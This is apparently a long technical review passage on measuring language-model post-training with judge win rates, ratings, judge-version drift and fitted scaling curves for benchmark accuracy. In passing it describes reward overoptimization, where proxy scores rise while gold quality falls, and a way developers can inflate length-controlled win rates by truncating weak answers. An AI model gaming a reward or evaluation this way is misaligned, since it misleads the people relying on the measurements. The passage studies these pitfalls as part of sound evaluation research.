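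Real judges deviate from a single scale. Xu and colleagues used AlpacaEval to look for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. GPT-4 Turbo gave inconsistent preferences of this kind on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.5% for three similar ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on more than 20% of prompts in every case. When they judged each pair of responses in both orders, the inconsistencies did not produce a cycle between whole models, but some models still changed places in the ranking when the opponent changed. Checkpoints from one run resemble the three similar models, for which GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent.

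### Length bias and its correction

Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by asking the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one, compared with 50.0% by definition for the standard answers themselves. Claude 2.1's win rate was 9.2% with the concise instruction and 24.4% with the detailed one. If answers grow longer during post-training, a win-rate curve can therefore rise without much improvement in content.

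Dubois and colleagues proposed length-controlled win rates to correct for this. They extended the Bradley-Terry model to predict the judge's preference for model m over the opponent b on prompt x:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less. The third term allows for prompts that favour one of the models. After the equation is fitted, setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted win rates over all prompts estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

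The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for that improvement was modest (p = 0.07). Some length dependence remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when the requested length changed.

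Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and left intact only the strong ones that were about as long as the opponent's. The regression attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the corrected figure to 12.2%, but the penalty causes a problem for scaling fits. If nearly all of a checkpoint's answers are much longer than the opponent's, the length term hardly varies between prompts. The regression then can't separate length from quality and attributes most of the advantage to quality, so the correction is weakest for the checkpoints whose win rates length inflates most.

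Extra length can be useful, for example when a short answer leaves out a necessary step, and correcting for length removes some of that benefit. Plotting the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length at each checkpoint lets readers judge how much of a trend depends on length.

### The gold-reward law applied to win rates

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), was the first paper to apply the gold-reward law to win rates. It covers direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which train on the same kind of preference pairs. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, while SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough.

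They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model on 92,000 preference pairs using each method at seven values of β. In these methods, β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and it is unrelated to the β in the gold-reward law. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, with the two summaries of each post shown in random order.

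Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The runs with the weakest constraint often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model hardly declined under IPO. A version of DPO that penalizes length also overoptimized, so length was not the only cause.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the law for reinforcement learning,

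R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with the win rate in place of gold reward and d as the square root of KL divergence. Its typical error (root mean square) was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from using the square root on the horizontal axis, and the results give little reason to prefer the logarithmic form.

The formula is also awkward for win rates because it gives zero at d = 0, where the policy is identical to the reference policy and already wins some comparisons. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions an offset, an intercept or a transformation that would resolve this. If the formula describes the plain win rate, α no longer measures how fast the policy improves. Since log 1 = 0, the formula gives α at d = 1. If the reference policy wins 30% of comparisons and a policy at d = 1 wins 40%, α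 has to be about 40 points, although training added only 10. The curve also falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak, and gives negative win rates beyond that.

Applying the law to the log-odds would avoid these problems:

log(W / (1 − W)) = log(W₀ / (1 − W₀)) + d(α − β log d)

W is the win rate and W₀ is its starting value. This curve starts at W₀, stays between 0 and 100%, and still peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With W₀ = 30%, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak win rate is 65%. Rafailov and colleagues do not report this kind of fit.

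Their data could not have distinguished between similar curves. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. They also trained each configuration only once and reported no error bars. The rise and fall appears across methods and model sizes, so it is much better supported than any particular formula for it.

### Ratings from many opponents

An Elo-type rating combines a model's results against many opponents into one number. Researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once and then rescale the latent rewards. *SciArena* (2025) prefers this to the traditional chess method, which updates ratings after each game, so its results can depend on the order of the games. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, as *ArtifactArena* (2026) explains. One unit of latent reward equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points,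 and a lead of that size corresponds to a win rate of 73%.

Ratings have no ceiling, and every checkpoint can meet some opponents near its own level. The five checkpoints in the earlier table would lie on a straight line, with adjacent checkpoints 174 points apart. However, ratings require many comparisons. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) reports 87,958 matches among 167 models and variants, with two judge calls per match, and the 95% intervals for its main models were still about ±30 to 39 points. Between two closely matched models, a rating difference of 30 to 39 points changes the win rate by 4 to 6 percentage points.

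Ratings assume that one number can describe each model's strength against every opponent, so they average over a judge's inconsistent preferences without removing them. Even so, when Xu and colleagues compared all pairs of models instead of comparing each model with a single opponent, their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Extreme ratings also depend on the fitting method. If a checkpoint wins every comparison, the basic rating model gives it an infinite rating unless the fit includes a penalty or a prior.

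Only differences between ratings have meaning, and only within one fit. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with an immediate-answer proxy of the same size peaks at 961 Elo in one set of comparisons and 1,488 in another. Its lead over its counterpart trained with a reasoning proxy is more stable, at 158 and 135 points. The paper also fits separate ratings to the proxy's verdicts and the gold model's. Late in the run with the reasoning proxy, the proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,971 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The difference between the proxy and gold ratings is meaningless because they come from separate fits, but their movement in opposite directions is a sign of overoptimization. The earlier checkpoint should win about 85% of comparisons with the later one, according to the gold ratings.

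The same study gives the clearest recent example of a post-training trend fitted to ratings. With immediate-answer proxies, doubling the policy's size went with a gain of 176 points, so the larger policy should win 73% of comparisons with the smaller one. Doubling the proxy's size went with a gain of 136 points, or a 69% win rate. The fit's typical error is 51 points on the configurations used to fit it, and the researchers did not test it on a larger model. Their intervals for differences between runs may also be too narrow, because they resampled comparisons as if these were independent, although many shared a prompt or an answer. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* resamples whole prompts, which keeps related comparisons together.

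*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of extrapolation, using game-playing agents. The researchers ran agents on the same game levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They fitted ratings linearly against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 rating points in one game and 224 in the other. At ten times the largest compute used for fitting, the predictions were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points of win rate. At a hundred times, both predictions were about 80 rating points too high, equivalent to 11 percentage points of win rate. Average game score extrapolated much worse than the ratings did.

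The agents learned from game scores, not from a judge's preferences, so the result may not carry over to language models. Both long runs used a model size and training settings predicted from smaller runs, and part of the shortfall may come from imperfect settings. Zheng and colleagues add that a rating has no direct connection to the task. A gain of 241 points means that the new agent usually beats the old one, but it doesn't measure whether the new agent plays well enough for a given purpose.

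Other post-training studies use the win rate to check results from a different metric. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) measures its main results with reward models, then uses a separate judge to compare selected answers from its method with those from two baselines. Its method won 152 of 250 comparisons (60.8%) with one baseline and 136 of 250 (54.4%) with the other. Sampling error alone is about 6 points either way at 95% confidence, so only the first result is clearly above 50%.

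## Keeping the judge the same across a study

A large run may have a higher win rate than a small one because more training produced a better policy. Or the judge may have changed between the two measurements and now give different verdicts on the same answers, a problem called judge drift. Or the judge may have stayed the same but become less reliable because the large run's answers are harder to assess. The win rate alone can't show which of these happened. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for results that move after a change of judge, and points out that the judges' accuracy figures don't resolve it.

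### Why judges change

Researchers often use a judge through an API, an interface for sending text to a model on a company's servers. Some model names point to whichever version the company currently offers, so the judge can change without any change to the researcher's code. Companies also withdraw old versions. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through a study of essay grading, after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

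Editing the judge's prompt can have the same effect as changing the judge model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning, using two judges and ten questions, and the majority verdict flipped between prompts in 5 of the 20 cases. The effect depends on the judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), adding the written rules for a task to the prompt made no real difference to a weaker judge but made the strongest one too strict.

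Sampling settings usually matter less than wording. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved one judge's alignment score by at most 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for small changes of wording. Even at a temperature of 0, however, a judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. If such flips go equally in both directions, they add noise to a win rate without shifting it.

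### How much scores move between versions

Four studies from 2026 each gave the same material to an older and a newer version of a judge. Sunkavalli used practice essays for a Brazilian school exam. Guo's *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* used conference papers under review, and Zhang and Yang's *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* used research proposals. Li's *Who Drifted* used answers from AI assistants and also tested a stricter prompt.

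| Study | Change of judge | Effect on scores for the same material |
|---|---|---|
| Guo | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Share of papers accepted fell by 52 points |
| Guo | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Share of papers accepted fell by 53 points |
| Sunkavalli | Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Rose by 45 on a scale of 0 to 1,000 |
| Sunkavalli | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Fell by 133 on the same scale |
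| Zhang and Yang | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Rose by 0.33 standard deviations |
| Zhang and Yang | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Fell by 0.73 standard deviations |
| Li | Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash | Helpfulness rose by 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Li | Stricter prompt, same model | Helpfulness fell by 0.15 on the same scale |

It is hard to predict whether an update will make a judge stricter or more generous. Claude Sonnet became more generous with one update and much stricter with the next. Some updates change little. In Guo's study, five of eleven updates changed the share of accepted papers by at most 12 percentage points. A stricter judge isn't necessarily a worse one. After Guo rewrote the reviews in a neutral format, those from Claude Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. A third model found support in the papers for a similar share of the weaknesses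 from both.

New versions also rank material differently. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeated runs of a single version. Zhang and Yang found that when an open-weight judge moved to its next version, 37% to 59% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Ordinary noise explained much of this turnover, but the version change added 12 to 35 percentage points. One update made the judge nearly useless, because Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different justification for each.

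These studies scored one item at a time. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that starts rating both answers equally higher may still give the same verdict. The evidence on pairwise judging is more reassuring. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on three sets of human-labelled comparisons. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between neighbouring releases, and no difference was statistically significant. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that pairwise judging predicted model performance about equally well with any of three strong judges.

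Two judges can be equally accurate and still give different win rates. Suppose people prefer the policy's answer on half the prompts, and two judges each disagree with them on 20% of all prompts. If one judge's errors all favour the policy and the other's all favour the opponent, the first gives a win rate of 70% and the second 30%.

These studies show how much a judge's scores can change between versions, but none of them fitted a scaling curve, so they don't show how much that change would alter a fit. The effect on the fit depends on which runs each version judged.

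### How drift becomes a false slope

Suppose a team trains four policies, each with ten times the compute of the one before. If the same judge assessed them all, their win rates would be 50%, 52%, 54% and 56%, a gain of 2 points per tenfold increase. The team judges the two small runs in spring and the two large ones in autumn. In between, the judge's provider releases a new version that scores the policies' style higher, which adds 4 points to their win rates. The measured win rates are therefore 50%, 52%, 58% and 60%.

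A log-linear fit to these numbers has a slope of 3.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. At a thousand times the compute of the largest run, it predicts a win rate of 71%, while the true trend gives 62%, so the 4-point shift leads to a 9-point error in the forecast. The residuals don't reveal the problem, because every measurement lies within 1.2 points of the line, which is less than the standard error for 500 prompts.

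The same drift does less harm if it is unrelated to compute. If the team judges the middle two runs in spring and the smallest and largest in autumn, it measures 54%, 52%, 54% and 60%. The fitted slope is still the correct 2 points, but the line is 2 points too high, and the rest of the drift appears as scatter around it. Assigning dates at random gives the right slope on average, but with only four runs, there is a one in six chance that both large runs end up in autumn, so a small study should balance the dates deliberately.

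A team that has already judged its small runs in spring and its large ones in autumn can fit a separate offset for each judge version. In this example, the win rate rises by 2 points within each season, so the fit recovers the correct slope. But the fit uses only comparisons within a season, which makes the slope's standard error 2.2 times as large. It also assumes that the judge update shifted every run's win rate by the same amount.

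### When the policy outgrows the judge

Even a constant error rate distorts a win-rate curve. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 90% of prompts, whichever answer they prefer. True win rates of 50%, 60% and 70% then appear as 50%, 58% and 66%, because the judge's errors pull the result towards 50%. If agreement falls from 90% at the first checkpoint to 80% at the second and 70% at the third, the measured win rates are 50%, 56% and 58%, so the curve seems to level off even though the policy is improving steadily.

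Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of decline in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on weaker models' answers to mathematics problems, then tested them on stronger models' answers. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. In each test, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. Every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. The study used fine-tuned judges with 8 or 24 billion parameters, so a large general-purpose model might lose less accuracy.

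Retraining the judges on answers from the stronger models improved their accuracy on such answers by up to 7.6 points. Doing this halfway through a scaling study would fix the decline in accuracy but introduce judge drift. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on the weaker models' answers, though, so a team could use one to re-judge every answer in the study.

Reliability can vary even between policies of similar strength. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it with Youden's J:

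J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.18 when it judged Gemma 3 12B.

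That judge belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, so it may show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. But Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either model, showed a similar gap (0.38 and 0.09), so shared family can't fully explain it. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests for self-preference by checking whether the gap between two judges' scores changes when the model being scored is from one judge's own family. Across three pairs of judges, no judge favoured its own family by more than 0.03, which was smaller than the uncertainty in any single model's score. MA-Bench uses a detailed rubric, which leaves less room for taste than an open question about which answer is better.

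Self-preference would create a false slope only if it changed with scale, for example because larger policies wrote more like the judge. Choosing a judge from a different family than both the policy and the opponent reduces this risk.

### Keeping measurements comparable

Before the first measurement, the team should choose a judge that will remain available. An open-weight model is the safest choice because the team can keep its own copy. A dated API version is the next best, but the provider can still withdraw it or change the software that runs it. The team should also keep the prompt, sampling settings, answer order and tie rule the same throughout the study. A fixed judge can still be inaccurate, and one that can assess the small runs may be too weak for the large ones. Testing it on answers from the strongest model available gives some early warning of this weakness.

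The team should store every answer from the policy and the opponent, because generating them again would produce different text. It should also store the judge's raw output, since software has to extract the verdict from it. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software recorded a win for answer A whenever it couldn't read the first verdict. They hadn't saved the raw text, so they couldn't tell how often this happened. With stored answers, the team can judge everything again, but not with a version of the judge that the company has withdrawn.

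The judge should also score an anchor set, a fixed collection of stored answers, at every date. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in their scores beyond noise must come from the judge or its settings. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100. If an update flips 7% of verdicts in the policy's favour and 3% against it, detecting the resulting 4-point shift in win rate takes about 480 comparisons, for a test at the 5% level with 80% power.

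Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Li tried the common method of repeating a test at the 5% level after every new score, and it raised an alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. A study with several judging dates should use a stricter threshold for each test.

The anchor set should include answers from both small and large runs. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 higher. The average shift was 0.11, and the data were consistent with no average shift. In a scaling study, the same change would make the curve steeper while barely moving the anchor set's average score. Anchors also can't be used to check whether the judge makes more mistakes on a new policy's answers, because the set contains none of them.

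If the anchors show that the judge has changed, the team should re-judge all the stored answers with the new version. For 12 checkpoints and 500 prompts, judged in both orders, this takes 12,000 calls. Adjusting the old scores takes fewer calls but is less reliable. Zhang and Yang tried to predict the new scores from the old ones with a straight line. For Qwen, a line fitted to 40 or more proposals typically explained about 80% of the average shift. For Gemma, 77% of the lines fitted to 80 proposals explained less than two-thirds of it. Re-judging puts every run on the same scale, but it doesn't show that the new judge is better. The new curve may also have a different slope, because the two versions score different qualities highly.

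People should then judge a sample of the same comparisons from several points along the curve. A sample from the small runs alone would miss a decline in the judge's reliability on the large ones. Human labels contain errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that those errors distort the judge's estimated error rates. If the judge and the human raters each make independent errors on 10% of prompts, they agree on only 82% of them, so the judge looks less reliable than it is.

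Finally, the team can use this sample to correct the win rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For win rates, sensitivity is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the policy's answer, and specificity is how often it agrees when they prefer the opponent's. If both are 80%, the correction raises a measured win rate of 56% to 60%. It also makes the estimate less precise. With 500 judged prompts and 200 human labels, split evenly between the two preferences, the standard error rises from 2.2 points to about 6.

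*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that this formula gave intervals too wide to be useful, while other methods gave narrower ones that still contained the true win rate. One of them, PPI++, starts with the win rate from human labels and adjusts it using the judge's results. Suppose people prefer the policy on 56% of a labelled sample, while the judge prefers it on 60% of that sample and 63% of all prompts. PPI++ adds some or all of the 3-point difference between the judge's two rates to the human rate, for a result of at most 59%. It needs a labelled sample for every policy.

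Lee and colleagues' formula needs only one labelled sample for the whole study if the judge's error rates are the same at every checkpoint. If the rates differ, a shared correction can rank models in the wrong order with high confidence, as Fiedler shows for the two models on the biology questions.

The same problem affects the example in which the judge's agreement with people fell from 90% to 70%. Correcting all three checkpoints with the first one's error rates gives win rates of 50%, 57.5% and 60%, so the curve still seems to level off, although the true values are 50%, 60% and 70%. Using separate error rates for each checkpoint would give the right values on average. But even with 500 judged prompts and 200 human labels at the last checkpoint, the standard error of its corrected win rate would be about 10 points, too large to tell steady improvement from a plateau.

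## Fitting to benchmark accuracy

For problems with known answers, a researcher can replace the judge with an automatic check and fit a curve to the pass rate. A fixed check doesn't drift as a judge can. But a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten, and the forecast for a large run depends heavily on where it levels off.

### A log-sigmoid fit, step by step

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning runs, including a single run of 100,000. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several passes over about 53,000 mathematics problems. A model can memorize the answers to repeated problems, so they fitted their curves only to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems.

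They sampled 16 answers to each of these problems every 100 training steps, so the standard error due to sampling answers is below 0.4 percentage points. The standard error due to the choice of problems is larger, up to 1.6 points, but it mostly shifts the whole curve up or down because every checkpoint is tested on the same problems.

The researchers fitted the log-sigmoid law, which has a starting pass rate R₀, an asymptote A, a halfway point C_mid and a steepness B. The total gain is A − R₀, and the policy has made a fraction 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B) of it by compute C. For a run with their standard settings, the fit gave A = 0.610, C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours and B = 1.92.

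| Compute | GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 2,542 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 5,084 | 1 / (1 + 0.264) = 79% |
| 4 × C_mid | 10,168 | 1 / (1 + 0.070) = 93% |

Doubling the compute from C_mid adds 29% of the gain, and doubling it again adds 14%. Further training can add at most the remaining 7%.

Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit A, B and C_mid together, so they used a grid search. They paired each value of A from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with 100 evenly spaced values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000. For each of these 7,100 pairs they found the best value of B, then kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

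They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate climbed quickly there before it settled into the S-shaped trend. In the 100,000-hour run, a fit to the first 50,000 hours gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70 with or without these early points. The cut-off matters more for less stable training methods, which can stall for a while early in training.

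To estimate the error in A, they trained three runs with the same settings. The fitted asymptotes varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they set a margin of 0.02 and treated methods within it as tied. Three runs are a small sample for setting this margin. When they varied the number of answers per training problem, A ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, a spread of 0.025 that slightly exceeds the margin, although they describe the curves as essentially unchanged.

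There is no similar margin for B, partly because errors in A and B can offset each other. A curve with a higher asymptote and a smaller B can pass close to the same points. When two methods tied on A, Khatri and colleagues refitted both with the same average asymptote and compared the new values of B. Their preferred loss function, the formula that training optimizes, had a B of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for an older alternative, so it approached its asymptote faster.

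Their main forecast used the first 50,000 hours of the longest run to predict the rest, and the later measurements followed the predicted curve closely. This run had a C_mid of 10,909 hours, so the fitted curve had made 93% of its gain by hour 50,000 and 98% by hour 100,000. The predicted rise over the second half was therefore about 3 percentage points at most. The result is good evidence that the run levelled off near the predicted pass rate, but other curves that had flattened by hour 50,000 would have passed the same test.

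### The case against a power law

Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, A − D / C^B, to the 100,000-hour run. The fitted asymptote, A, depended strongly on which points they included.

| Part of the run used for the fit | Asymptote of the power law | Asymptote of the log-sigmoid law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The pass rate levelled off near 0.65, but a developer who trusted the first power law would have expected it to approach 1.

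The two laws agree at high compute. To see why, write x for (C_mid / C)^B, so that the log-sigmoid law becomes

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + x)

When C is much larger than C_mid, x is small and 1 / (1 + x) is close to 1 − x. Substituting this gives

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(1 − x) = A − (A − R₀) · x

and putting back the definition of x gives

R ≈ A − (A − R₀) · C_mid^B / C^B = A − D / C^B

with D = (A − R₀) · C_mid^B. With B = 1.92, the approximation is excellent at four times C_mid, where both forms give about 93% of the gain. At twice C_mid the power law gives 74% instead of 79%. At C_mid itself it gives no gain at all instead of half, and at lower compute it falls below the starting score.

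A power law can therefore match only the upper part of the S. On a logarithmic compute axis, the log-sigmoid curve gets steeper until C_mid and flatter afterwards, while a power law only gets flatter. The window that began at 1,500 hours, about a seventh of C_mid, included much of the steepening part. To pass near those points, the power law had to bend very gently, which raised its asymptote. Khatri and colleagues recovered the right asymptote from a power law only when they used late data, such as hours 30,000 to 60,000. A forecast that requires so much training first is of little use to a developer.

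This comparison uses a single run. The grid search also capped the log-sigmoid law's asymptote at 0.800, whereas the power law's could go up to 1.0. The cap probably didn't affect the result, since the best value of 0.645 was well inside the grid.

### Other choices of vertical axis

Other researchers have fitted or plotted accuracy in ways that can't be put on the same axis as these results. Tan and colleagues fitted the error rate, and Shen and colleagues fitted short stretches of the accuracy curve. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced a new reasoning model, includes plots of accuracy on the training problems.

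| Study | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems | GPU-hours | Log-sigmoid |
| Tan and colleagues | Error rate on 500 held-out mathematics problems, on a log scale | Floating-point operations or number of training problems, on a log scale | Power law with no floor |
| Shen and colleagues | Pass@1 on chess puzzles of medium difficulty | Floating-point operations in reinforcement learning, on a log scale | Straight line |
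| Meta | Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data; accuracy on a held-out set in a second plot | Training steps | Described as log-linear for the training data |

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For a model of size N, they fitted

log(error rate) = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where E(N) sets the height of the line and k(N) measures how efficiently the model learns. They found that k increases with model size but with diminishing returns, and described this with

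k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

For the base models (those without earlier instruction tuning), a fit to the early part of each run gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. These values imply the following efficiencies.

| Model size (parameters) | k | Fall in the error rate for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
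| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| No limit | 0.135 | 27% |

The falls are relative to the current error rate. The largest base model finished with an average error rate of 43.6%, so ten times as much compute would lower it to about 33.5%. Halving the 43.6% error rate would take about 430 times as much compute.

The evidence that efficiency saturates is limited. The formula has an upper limit built in, and Tan and colleagues had only one model above 32 billion parameters. Fitting only the models up to that size gave a K_max of 0.152 instead of 0.135. Using error rate as the metric also contributes to the pattern. A model that improves from 5% to 15% correct cuts its error rate by 11%, while one that improves from 50% to 60% cuts it by 20%, although both gain ten points. Weak models can therefore have a smaller k than strong ones even when their accuracy rises just as fast.

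The close fits don't establish the shape of the curve either. Tan and colleagues report R² values above 0.99, but each seems to be calculated across all model sizes together. Final error rates ranged from 94% for the smallest base model to 44% for the largest, so differences between models account for much of the variation. In an appendix, the researchers note that individual learning curves look S-shaped on logarithmic axes. They offer a second law for the same data, in which error falls along an S-shaped curve towards a level that more training can't reduce. This law had an R² of 0.995 for each of five models when fitted to the first 30% of the training steps.

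Tan and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models. The same formula fitted well, but K_max was 0.089, against 0.128 for the corresponding Qwen models. They warn that such coefficients depend on the evaluation problems and have no universal meaning. For example, training on mathematics lowered the error rate on several outside mathematics tests, barely changed it on programming and science questions, and raised it on logic puzzles for some of the larger models.

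Shen and colleagues used the log-sigmoid law to interpret their slope, the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Differentiating the law with respect to log₁₀ C gives

slope = B · ln 10 · (R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀)

The slope is largest when the policy has made half of its gain and shrinks towards zero near the start and the ceiling. With B = 1.92, the slope at the halfway point is 1.1 times the total gain per tenfold increase in compute. It falls to 0.4 times once the policy has made 90% of the gain. Two runs with the same B can therefore have very different slopes just because they are at different stages.

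Across 36 runs, the slope increased with the number of pre-training tokens (correlation 0.84). Some of this increase may come from the runs' positions on the curve, since weakly pre-trained models start near zero on medium puzzles and the formula gives small slopes there. Shen and colleagues call the link a local trend that holds only away from saturation. They found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

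They also tested their combined law, which predicts pass@1 from pre-training and reinforcement learning compute. When they left out one run at a time, the typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model (680 million parameters), the error on those runs was 4.8 points. The law was much less accurate at extrapolating to a larger model than at filling gaps between known runs.

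Meta's training-data plot shows results on the same problems the policy was rewarded on, so the rise combines better reasoning with learning those particular problems. The second plot, on held-out tasks, is better evidence of general improvement. Meta describes that growth as smooth and predictable, but the text gives no slope, asymptote or error margin to test the claim against.

A trend that is straight when plotted against training steps may bend when plotted against compute. On some evaluations, Meta's policy first improved by writing longer reasoning, then learned to shorten it because of a length penalty, and later lengthened it again. Longer answers take more compute to generate, so the compute per step changes during such a run.

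### What a fitted asymptote means

A fitted asymptote is an extrapolation of the pass rate that a policy would approach if training continued with the same method, training problems, and evaluation. Changes in training can move it, so it isn't the limit of what the underlying model can learn.

Khatri and colleagues changed A several times with the same 8-billion-parameter model. In an early version of their method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished method, raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens increased A from 0.610 to 0.645, and larger batches also raised it. These effects depend on one another, since removing the precise arithmetic from the finished method changed A by no more than the 0.02 margin.

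Pre-training also affects the asymptote. In ten runs with the same model size and training method, Shen and colleagues found asymptotes from 0.12 to 0.47, and models with a lower pre-training loss had higher ones. The team fitted asymptotes only for its models with 20 million parameters, because larger models would have needed about ten times as much compute to reach the plateau.

Even for a single policy, the asymptote and the speed at which accuracy approaches it depend on the problems used to measure accuracy. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together and fitted a curve to each subject.

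| Outcome metric | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Share of the gain at 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on mathematics | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | 93% |
| Pass rate on programming | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 88% |

Programming reached its halfway point earlier than mathematics but approached its ceiling more slowly. A developer who watched only the mathematics curve would underestimate how much programming would still improve.

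An asymptote of 0.645 also does not determine which problems the policy would solve. The policy might solve 64.5% of the problems every time and never solve the rest, or solve every problem on 64.5% of its attempts. Only results from more than one attempt per problem can distinguish these cases.

### Faulty problems and lucky guesses

An asymptote below 100% may come from the benchmark rather than the policy. If an answer key is wrong, or a unit test requires a detail that the problem doesn't specify, the checker rejects correct answers. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, found such tests.

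Suppose a fraction f of the problems always reject correct answers, and these problems are no harder or easier than the others. Then

measured pass rate = (1 − f) · true pass rate

If a fraction f of the problems are faulty and every answer to them is marked wrong, R₀ and A are both multiplied by 1 − f, while B and C_mid stay the same. A perfect policy would score only 1 − f. If 3% of the problems were faulty, a true asymptote of 0.665 would appear as 0.645. That difference is as large as Khatri and colleagues' margin of error, but repeated runs would not reveal it because every run uses the same faulty problems.

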